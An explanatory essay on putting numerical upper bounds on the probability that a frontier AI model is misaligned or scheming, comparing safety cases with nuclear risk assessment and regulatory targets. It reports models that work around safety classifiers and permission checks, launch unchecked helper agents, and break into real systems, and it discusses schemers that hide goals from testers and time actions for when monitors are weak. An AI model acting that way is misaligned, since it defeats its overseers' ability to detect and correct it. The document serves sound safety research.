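# Numerical upper bounds on the probability that a frontier AI model is misaligned

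## What "below one percent" would be a probability of

A numerical upper bound on misalignment is a statement such as "the chance that this AI model is misaligned is below one percent". Developers and regulators want to be able to make such statements because they have to decide whether to release a model, or use it inside the company, before anyone knows for certain how it will behave. Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft face a similar decision and have long quantified the risk. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic opened to vetted users in September 2026.

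A model is misaligned if it is disposed to act against what its developers and users legitimately intend, for some reason other than honest error or lack of ability. For example, a model is misaligned if it counts the rows of a spreadsheet correctly but reports a different total to earn a better grade, but not if it simply miscounts them. Scheming is a form of misalignment in which the model hides its misaligned goals from the people who test or oversee it while it pursues them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the example of an AI system working inside a company whose interests it does not share. The staff will probably notice and correct the system's aims unless it can conceal them, in which case detection becomes extremely difficult and a good test result is only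 weak evidence that the system is aligned.

A developer would put its number in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI and reports that six British industries already use it. Its definition of a safety case requires the developer to show that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a set period is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1 percent.

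Suppose a developer writes in the safety case for a newly trained model that there is a "below one percent chance of scheming". A reader could interpret this claim in at least three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

### Credence, failure rate and probability of harm

On the most literal reading, "below one percent" is the probability that one particular model is a schemer. Training has fixed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these either make it a schemer or they do not. The uncertainty comes only from our not knowing which, so the one percent is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It is similar to a doctor's one percent for a disease that her patient either has or doesn't have.

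A failure rate, by contrast, is a frequency that people can count, the share of runs in which a model does a specified bad thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives an example. The company's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with the permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored completions (individual model responses). The true rate may be higher, because the figure covers only what the monitors looked at and recognised.

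Finally, the developer might mean the probability that something seriously bad happens over a period of use. This probability matters most to a regulator, and Anthropic has so far described it only in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), reporting on the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, called the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low without giving a number, although the same document reports a failure rate to the hundredth of a percent.

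An example with invented numbers shows how much the first two quantities differ. Suppose two models are run 10,000 times each. Model A has a one percent chance of being a schemer. For simplicity, assume it misbehaves in every run if it is a schemer and in none if it isn't. Model B is certainly not a schemer, but it has a quirk that makes it misbehave in one percent of runs. The expected number of bad runs is 100 for both. But model A has a 99 percent chance of producing no bad runs and a one percent chance of producing 10,000, while model B will almost certainly produce between 70 and 130.

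The difference arises because every copy of model A runs on the same weights. Ten thousand runs are not ten thousand independent throws of the dice if a single unknown fact settles them all. (Scheming need not be quite so uniform. Balesni and colleagues expect the most worrying schemers to hold the same goals across interactions, probably because the weights encode them, and consider less consistent scheming easier to contain.)

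A competent schemer would behave well whenever it suspected a test, rather than misbehave in every run as the simplification assumes. Testers would very probably catch model B's quirk within a few hundred runs, and the developer could then repair it or monitor for it. Model A might pass every test whether it was a schemer or not. A developer that reports a low failure rate in testing has therefore said nothing about its credence in scheming unless it can also show that a schemer would have failed the tests.

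Neither figure is a probability of harm. Suppose users run model B a million times a year and one bad run in a million does serious damage. Then 10,000 bad runs a year produce a yearly chance of serious damage of just under one percent. This third "one percent" results only from the invented figures for usage and damage. The damage per bad run might be far smaller if model B's quirk were flattering its users, or far larger if it were deleting backups.

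### From scheming to unacceptable outcomes

Balesni and colleagues connect the credence with the probability of harm. They treat a safety case as a claim about the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome at some point in its lifecycle, and they write this probability as a product:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

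The first factor concerns the model's ability, including its ability to reason strategically about its own situation. The second concerns whether a model with that ability will form misaligned goals and try to pursue them covertly. The third depends on what the model could do if it tried and on obstacles such as monitoring or restricted access. The developer specifies which outcomes count as unacceptable. One of the paper's examples is a model that poisons its successor's training data undetected. The formula covers the model's whole lifecycle because this could happen inside the company before the public has used the model.

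The hypothetical developer's sentence refers to the product of the first two factors. With invented values of 50 percent for ability and 2 percent for inclination, the chance of scheming is one percent. If a schemer would then have a 10 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and doing something unacceptable, the overall probability is 0.1 percent. The overall probability would also be 0.1 percent for a model that certainly can scheme, has a 20 percent chance of doing so, and would then have a 0.5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. A regulator might accept both models based on the overall probability, even though the second model's chance of scheming is far above the developer's claimed limit of one percent and the first model's is exactly at it.

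The authors use the formula to organise their reasoning and do not recommend filling it in. They expect that current methods would very likely produce miscalibrated numbers, so that events given a one percent chance would happen more or less often than one time in a hundred. They also would not rest a safety case mainly on the second factor, because the science behind it is too young. They prefer to argue that the model is unable to scheme, or that it could do no serious harm if it did.

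The more capable the hypothetical developer's model, the closer the first factor comes to one, and the more the claim depends on the factor that Balesni and colleagues trust least. It is not getting easier to argue that a model is unable to scheme. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues judged that frontier models were almost capable of the reasoning that scheming requires. By September 2026 Anthropic ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company took this only as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and its monitoring had found no long-horizon strategic deception.

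### An estimate and an upper bound

"About one percent" is the developer's best estimate, which may be too high or too low. "Below one percent" is an upper bound, a figure that the developer claims the true value does not exceed. A bound is more useful for safety decisions, since underestimating the risk does more harm than overestimating it. It is also a stronger claim, since a developer whose best estimate is 0.8 percent cannot promise that the true value is below one percent.

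The strength of an upper bound depends on its confidence level. For a failure rate, confidence has a well-established meaning. A bound with 95 percent confidence comes from a method that, over many repetitions with fresh batches of tests, would produce a limit at or above the true rate at least 95 times in 100. The same evidence supports a higher bound at a higher confidence level. For example, one batch of tests might allow the developer to claim a failure rate below roughly 0.5 percent with 80 percent confidence, below one percent with 95 percent confidence, or below 1.5 percent with 99 percent confidence. If the developer doesn't have to state the confidence level, it can report whichever figure looks best.

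An upper bound on a credence is harder to interpret, because the model either is a schemer or isn't, and so there is no true rate for the bound to contain. The developer can instead say how it dealt with its own uncertainty. It might take the pessimistic end of the range wherever the evidence leaves a range, and report that the result is still below one percent. Or it might report that every expert it consulted arrived at a probability below one percent. These are different claims, and the second could be true simply because the experts all made the same mistake.

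### How the definition changes the answer

Developers and researchers define "misaligned" and "scheming" differently, and the probability can range from near zero to near certainty depending on the definition.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is the clearest case. It treats misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which reproduces its definitions. A computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions. First, a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Second, it influences the model's output or plausibly could. The computation need not be observable, so a model that schemes silently and then gives a harmless-looking answer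 has still performed a misaligned computation if the scheming influenced the answer.

A definition of this kind has the advantage that nobody has to decide what a model is "really like" deep down, but it makes the question "is this model misaligned?" nearly useless. A frontier model performs so many computations that some will meet the two conditions. If a model produced a million completions a day, for example, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean a hundred cases every day. The probability that the model is misaligned at least sometimes is then almost one, so no developer could put a useful upper bound on it.

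Anthropic's models broke into real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity exercises that mistakenly gave them internet access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary in its environment. Anthropic calls the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise. On this account, the models were misaligned without pursuing a hidden project of their own.

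Anthropic therefore adds qualifying terms, and a bound is meaningful only if it uses them. Misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic lists, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. It is pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it occurs in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss it. It is known if the company has reason to think it exists. Anthropic considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive very unlikely, but is less confident about the context-dependent kind.

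Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the narrow context could be the model's confidence that it is not in training or a test. This seems right. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it is close to the standard picture of a schemer, and under Anthropic's terms it would count as a case of context-dependent misalignment. This matters for the hypothetical developer because a bound of one percent on severe pervasive misalignment, however well supported, would not cover such a model.

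The word "scheming" also has a wide and a narrow use. Balesni and colleagues apply it to any AI system that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, at whatever stage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report did much to establish the term, reserves it for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later. His figure of about 25 percent is a credence in scheming in this narrower sense, under stated assumptions about how the model is trained. Balesni and colleagues widened the definition because a model could also begin to scheme after training, for example in response to something it reads during deployment.

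The wide definition includes every case the narrow one does, so a one percent limit on scheming in the wide sense also applies to the narrow sense, but not the reverse. A limit on the wide sense also involves a forecast about how the model will be used, as well as a judgement about its weights. Whether a model schemed its way through training is settled by the time training ends, but whether it will ever scheme in the wide sense depends partly on situations it has yet to encounter.

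### What a complete claim has to fix

The hypothetical developer's sentence is too incomplete to check. It must first specify an event, which could be scheming in the wide or narrow sense, or a particular harm. If the event is a harm, the developer must also state its size. Clymer and colleagues consider a catastrophe of specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and count an AI system as its cause only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement.

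The claim must also identify the model, because developers test several snapshots during training, and applying evidence about an earlier snapshot to the final one requires further argument. The claim should also state the conditions of use. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. At release, a credence that the weights produce a schemer would be the same for both products, but the probability of harm could differ.

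The period matters when the claim covers the future, because a small monthly probability adds up over the years. Clymer and colleagues want every safety case to specify a deployment window and would require a new assessment before anyone extends it. The last item is the confidence level or, if the number is a credence, an explanation of how the developer handled its own uncertainty.

Here is a hypothetical example of the full claim. Taking the pessimistic end of every range in its evidence, a developer holds a credence below one percent that the final version of its model will covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals at any time during twelve months of use by the company's own engineers, under the monitoring described in the safety case. This claim does not cover use by outside customers, so the company would need a new argument if it wanted to sell the model to them in month six.

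## How nuclear core-damage frequencies are calculated, and how they compare with the accident record

Nuclear engineers have made claims of this kind for about fifty years. They estimate how often a reactor will have an accident that seriously damages its core, the assembly of uranium fuel that produces the heat. This core-damage frequency is given per reactor-year, or one reactor operating for one year. A typical estimate for an American plant is one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Nobody could measure a frequency that low by watching a single plant, so engineers calculate it from the failures of smaller parts, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

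### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

Analysts first list the initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives a loss of cooling water, a fire inside the plant and an earthquake as examples. Analysts then estimate how often each event occurs. These frequencies are averages, so a plant that loses its outside electricity supply 0.05 times a year will go 20 years between losses on average, but could have two in the same year.

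For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree. It branches at every safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. After a pipe breaks, for example, emergency cooling either starts or doesn't, and if it doesn't, a backup may or may not take over. Every path through the tree ends in safe recovery or core damage.

The analysts now need a failure probability for each branch. Whole cooling systems fail too rarely to estimate this directly from past failures, so the analysts draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If either of two pumps can supply enough water, both must fail before the system does. If a pump needs electricity and an open valve, losing either one is enough to disable it.

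Analysts can estimate how often pumps and valves fail from past records, because these parts are so common. They usually start with a failure rate for the whole industry and adjust it to the experience of the plant they are studying. They also estimate how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes.

Finally, for each path that ends in core damage, the analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probabilities along the path, then add up the results. There may be thousands of these paths, and some overlap. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* gives the example of a loss of outside power, which also stops the normal flow of water to the plant's boilers. An analyst who lists the two as separate initiating events must avoid counting the same risk twice.

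The calculated core-damage frequency is uncertain because its inputs are uncertain. In an example from Siu and colleagues, analysts are 90 percent sure that a plant's core-damage frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 37,000 because the high values pull it up. The NRC generally compares the mean with its guidelines. In this example, the true frequency has a 24 percent chance of being above the mean. An upper bound with 95 percent confidence would be 1 in 10,000, nearly four times the mean.

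### When two systems fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Take an invented plant where an initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year, or about once a decade. Two cooling systems should respond, and either could protect the core alone. Each fails with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the frequency of core damage is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or 1 in 100,000

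Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that disables both systems at once. It might be a flood in the room where both pumps stand, or an error that the same technician makes on each of them. The failure probability of 0.01 then consists of 0.001 for shared failures and 0.009 for separate ones. Both systems fail if the shared cause strikes or if two separate failures coincide:

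0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) = about 0.00011 a year, or roughly 1 in 10,000

Core damage is now about eleven times as frequent, although neither system has become less reliable. The shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of the total frequency. Adding a third cooling system of the same type would reduce the frequency to 1 in 10 million if failures were independent, but it stays at about 1 in 10,000 if the shared cause disables all three systems.

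Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each fails in one percent of tests whether or not they tend to fail together. The analyst has to know how often they fail together, and joint failures are much rarer than single ones. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC listed common-mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way, among the mechanisms that analysts had recognised less well in the 1970s.

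### The Reactor Safety Study

Before probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the American authorities relied on expert opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 government study of a worst-case accident that would kill 3,400 people. From a poll of experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the probability of such an accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

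The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that worked on it for three years. They calculated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. (A core melt is more severe than core damage, but analysts often treat the two as equivalent because one tends to follow the other quickly.)

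The executive summary compared nuclear accidents with other disasters and claimed that an accident killing 1,000 people at one of the 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many. Notes under the charts gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. Applying that factor to the core-melt figure gives a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

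Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The group published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). It could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. It was certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. It blamed a shortage of data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, which Rasmussen's team had been unable to do. Other errors overstated the risk. For example, the team had given operators too little credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

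Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that no event tree or fault tree can be complete, so analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out contributes little. The reviewers nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he doubted anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

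Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study's central estimate but conceded that its range was too narrow. Drawing on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, it concluded that, most likely, the study's mean was 12 times too high and its error bars were 13 times too small. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

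In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but still allowed them to use the probabilities to compare designs. The NRC continued to support PRA.

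Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was 1.5 percent, or about 7 percent at the pessimistic end of the study's range. The accident made it hard to believe the suggestion that the true risk was 12 times lower, although a single accident couldn't refute the estimate.

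The accident also supported the study's finding that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. When Rasmussen's team reported this, regulators were concentrating on the rupture of a large pipe, and Lewis and colleagues later complained that the NRC's priorities still did not reflect the finding. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a small leak through a stuck valve, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling.

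### Predicted frequencies and actual accidents

More recent PRAs give frequencies close to Rasmussen's. Siu and colleagues collected estimates, mostly from 2008 or later, for 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000.

The alternative is to divide the number of accidents by the reactor-years of experience. In 2012 the physicist Thomas Cochran based such an estimate on 15,400 reactor-years of operation worldwide. He counted six damaged reactors: Fermi 1 near Detroit, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues, who reproduce his data, also give a longer list that he used in 2011. It adds five older cases, including early reactors at Chapelcross in Scotland and Saint-Laurent in France. Dividing 15,400 reactor-years by the number of accidents on each list gives the following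 frequencies:

| Accidents counted | Fukushima as three accidents | Fukushima as one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 5,100 |
| The same, plus Fermi 1 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Cochran's longer list | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,700 |

With roughly 400 reactors running since 2012, the world total of operating experience should now be about 21,000 reactor-years. This is an extrapolation from Cochran's figure, not the count kept by the International Atomic Energy Agency. There has been no further core-damage accident at a power reactor, so using this total would lower the frequencies in the table by about a quarter. The shortest list would then give one accident per 4,200 reactor-years if Fukushima counts as three accidents, and one per 7,000 if it counts as one.

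All of these figures are higher than the median American estimate of 1 in 20,000. They are about three times as high with a small count and the extrapolated total, and about fourteen times as high with the longest list and Cochran's total.

Fukushima should count three times in the average share of reactor-years that end in core damage, because three cores were damaged. But one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors, much like the shared cause in the invented plant, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about how often such accidents happen. Treating them as independent makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

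The number of accidents counted affects the comparison with PRA. Treating Cochran's six accidents as independent, Siu and colleagues calculated a 90 percent range of roughly 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,400. The median American estimate falls well outside that range. Kaiser counted only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a single Fukushima accident. His 95 percent range, about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,600, just includes the American median.

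We can infer even less from the American record alone, which consists of one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues' 90 percent range for the underlying frequency is about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. If the true frequency had been 1 in 20,000 throughout, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about one in six. The record is therefore compatible with the PRA estimates, but also with frequencies many times higher.

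### The dispute over the gap

Critics of PRA argue that its estimates are too low because analysts leave things out or make favourable assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that risk assessments assumed that ageing causes no damage and that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail, even though an embrittled vessel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to shut down. The group also complained that the assessments assumed far fewer worker mistakes than plants had experienced. After Fukushima, critics added that PRAs had not predicted the accident there.

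Siu and colleagues reply that a PRA doesn't predict which accident will happen next. Seven is the most likely total from two dice, but rolling a twelve doesn't prove that calculation wrong. Their reply is fair if the analysts included the accident and gave it a low probability, but not if they left it out, which Siu and colleagues acknowledge can happen when knowledge is limited.

Their reply to the accident statistics is stronger. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes all reactors are interchangeable, but they differ in design, location and operation, so an average that includes Chernobyl is a poor estimate for a modern American plant. The calculation also assumes reactors stay the same over time, but operators and regulators made many changes after Three Mile Island and in response to PRAs.

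This reply also makes the PRA figure harder to confirm. If every plant is different and changes after each accident, no plant will ever build up enough experience to test an estimate of 1 in 20,000. The improvements have very probably made accidents less frequent, but estimating by how much still requires the model. The problem is worse for new reactor designs, whose estimates run from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million. In its 1990 study, the NRC recommended caution with any figure below 1 in 100,000 because of the remaining uncertainties in PRA.

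The method has much better support for components and safety systems than for core-damage frequencies. NRC studies found that the failure rates PRAs used for selected components generally agreed with the components' actual performance, as expected, since the rates came from operating experience. PRA estimates for whole safety systems also agreed reasonably well with experience for four of the five types studied, and there was too little experience with the fifth for a useful comparison. Analysts can therefore be fairly confident in the estimates for components, and often in those for systems. They have less reason to be confident that the list of accidents is complete or that they have allowed for every way in which systems fail together.

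Defenders of PRA also emphasise its use in finding weak points, which depends less on the exact total. Rasmussen's team found that a check-valve problem contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. PRAs later showed how dangerous a complete loss of alternating-current power could be, which led the NRC in 1988 to require plants to withstand one for a specified time. An analyst can also calculate the risk before and after a proposed change. Many of the model's errors affect both results similarly, so the difference is more reliable than either total.

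Siu and colleagues, however, reject the view that the totals are meaningless and only the insights matter. The NRC uses core-damage frequencies in its decisions, alongside safety margins and other engineering evidence. A developer that based its whole case for an AI model on a number would be relying on that number more than nuclear regulators rely on core-damage frequencies.

### What an AI model lacks

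The developer would also have less to calculate with. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable. PRA depends on three conditions that an AI model does not meet:

- **Parts with known failure rates.** Engineers can say what a pump is for, and they have seen thousands of similar pumps fail. A model's weights do not divide into parts of this sort, and nobody has a failure record for the part that makes a model honest. The safeguards around a model, such as monitors and access controls, are more like cooling systems. A developer can test them separately, but it would also need to know how often they fail together.

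- **A stable design.** A reactor runs for decades, and its pumps resemble those in other plants. Developers replace frontier models within months and may train the next one differently. The objection to pooling different reactors therefore applies with more force to pooling different models, and a new model may be obsolete before it has built up a record of its own.

- **Failures that do not adapt to the test.** A pump that fails in one percent of emergencies should also fail in about one percent of realistic tests. A scheming model need not fail any test, and in use it could wait until several safeguards were weak at once. If two monitors each missed one percent of harmful actions in testing, multiplying the two figures would give a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but a model that could tell when both were likely to miss something could do far better than that.

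## Which target would be acceptable

After analysts estimate how often a reactor core might melt, someone must still decide what frequency is acceptable. The developer of a frontier model faces the same kind of decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) requires a safety case to show that a system is "safe enough", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe". Both phrases allow for a target, which is the highest probability or frequency of a bad outcome that the decision-maker will accept. The hypothetical developer's bound, "below one percent chance of scheming", could be correct and still be far above any sensible target.

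### Targets in nuclear power and aviation

Koessler and colleagues found no general guidance on choosing such a figure that they considered good, so they reviewed what regulators in other industries had done. Some regulators had started from risks that people already accept, such as the risk of driving. Very few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Most seemed to have copied a figure from another industry or country.

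The main figures from nuclear power and aviation are these:

| Figure | What it applies to | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Core damage at an American reactor | NRC guideline that supports its safety goals; not a licence condition |
| 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Severe core damage at a new plant | Goal of a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency; not binding |
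| 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant; "unacceptable" above this level | Guidance for the regulator's inspectors |
| 1 in a million per plant-year | The same risk; "broadly acceptable" below this level | Guidance for the regulator's inspectors |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | American guidance on meeting a rule that says "extremely improbable" |

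None of these figures is a strict limit. If a new calculation put an American reactor's core-damage frequency at 1 in 9,000, the NRC would look for the cause and might require changes, but the reactor would not lose its licence because of that result. In 1990 the NRC also kept 1 in 10,000 as its guideline for new American designs, although its staff had proposed the stricter figure.

British law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and the two British figures help inspectors apply that duty. A risk above the upper figure is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk falls between the two figures, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A developer in this range could not rely on its number alone. If another month of testing would halve the chance of scheming at modest cost, the developer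 would have to do it, however low the chance already was.

The aviation figure looks far stricter than the others, partly because it applies to only one fault at a time. It comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Engineers wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible faults that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each fault a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A developer who copied this limit would first have to count the ways in which its model could cause a catastrophe.

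Risk limits for American rocket launches show the same effect of scope. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The total permitted risk stayed almost the same, even though the new limit is more than three times as high as each old one.

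### From a yearly rate to a probability about one model

The total risk from a fixed rate grows with exposure. A reactor with a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year has a 0.6 percent chance of core damage over 60 years of operation. With four hundred such reactors, there is a 4 percent chance each year that at least one core is damaged somewhere in the world.

A model's weights already determine whether it is a schemer, so the probability that it schemed its way through training does not grow with hours of use. Switching the model off every night would not halve that probability. More use does raise the probability of a catastrophe, because it gives a schemer more opportunities to do harm. But a developer can apply a target per hour or per year to scheming only after specifying how scheming would lead to harm.

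The choice of unit can also make a target meaningless. A hypothetical developer that runs a million copies of its model in parallel all year would accumulate 8.76 billion hours of operation. It could meet aviation's target of 1 in a billion per hour and still expect about nine catastrophes a year.

A more sensible conversion starts from the probability of a catastrophe and works back to scheming. If scheming is the only route to the catastrophe, then:

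highest acceptable P(scheming) = highest acceptable P(catastrophe) ÷ P(catastrophe, given scheming)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The developer releases one model that year, and a schemer would have a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance of scheming must be below 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. The hypothetical developer's one percent is ten times this limit.

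The developer could meet the target by finding better evidence that the model is not scheming or by improving its safeguards. If the safeguards left a schemer only a one percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a one percent chance of scheming would be low enough. Improving the safeguards may well be easier, but the claim would then depend on their holding against a model trying to defeat them. The 1 in 10,000 also has to cover misuse and accidents. If the regulator reserved nine tenths of it for those dangers, the limit on scheming would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent.

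The acceptable probability for each model also depends on how many models are released. Suppose companies release 20 models in a year and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being a schemer. The chance that at least one is a schemer is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. To keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, with the same 10 percent chance that a schemer causes one, each model's chance of being a schemer would have to be below about 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000.

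Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because developers train their models in similar ways. If one shared flaw in training determines whether all 20 models are schemers, the chance of at least one schemer is only one percent, but in that case all 20 are schemers. The expected number of schemers is 0.2 either way. A regulator with a target for each model but none for the industry would not notice the difference between independent and shared risks.

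### Scaling a target up to the whole world

The industrial targets apply to accidents with a limited number of victims. Even a severe reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed, but some scenarios that AI researchers worry about would harm most people. A regulator who wants to adapt an industrial target to these scenarios has to decide how much rarer a larger disaster should be.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The simplest way to extend this limit to an accident that kills everyone is to keep the expected number of deaths per year the same. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years average 0.01 a year. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, an accident that killed everyone would have the same average if it happened once in 830 billion years,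 so the target would be roughly 1 in a trillion a year.

Even this extension treats one disaster with a thousand victims as no worse than a thousand accidents with one victim each. Many people consider the single disaster worse, and Dutch guidance for hazardous sites reduces the tolerated frequency by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. If we extended the British criterion using the Dutch rule, the target would be about 1 in 100 billion billion. Neither calculation includes the future generations that human extinction would prevent.

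No developer could support either figure with evidence, and the extension itself may be unsound. Regulators disagree even about disasters of ordinary size. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year, which British regulators set for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year, which Swiss regulators set for fixed installations and tunnels. When targets for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, a curve extended from 50 deaths to 8 billion deserves little trust.

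*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, objects more generally that talk of extinction distorts risk calculations. Almost any sacrifice seems tolerable if it might prevent extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. This is a good reason to set the estimate and the target separately. The number of people who could die affects how sure we should want to be that a model isn't scheming, but has no bearing on whether it is.

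A developer could avoid most of the extension by choosing a smaller harm, such as an accident with 50 deaths, to which the British criterion applies directly. If a schemer had a 10 percent chance (again an invented number) of causing such an accident within a year, the chance of scheming would have to be below 0.2 percent. The British criterion is the most usable of the borrowed figures because it specifies both a size of harm and a frequency. But a model that met it could still be far too dangerous if it could also cause much greater harm.

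### Figures that researchers have proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies set targets, which they call risk thresholds, but they don't recommend a particular number. A risk threshold combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, such as the number of deaths. Its main advantage over a limit on what a model can do is that it concerns the harm itself. It also allows a company to treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets separate limits on a model's hacking and biology skills might accept a hundred times more risk from one than the other without noticing.

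Another advantage is that the company commits itself before it knows the result. After spending heavily on a model, its managers will have a strong incentive to accept the estimated risk, whatever it is. A fixed target doesn't remove that incentive. The managers can lower the estimate instead, which may be easy because so much of it is a matter of judgement. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

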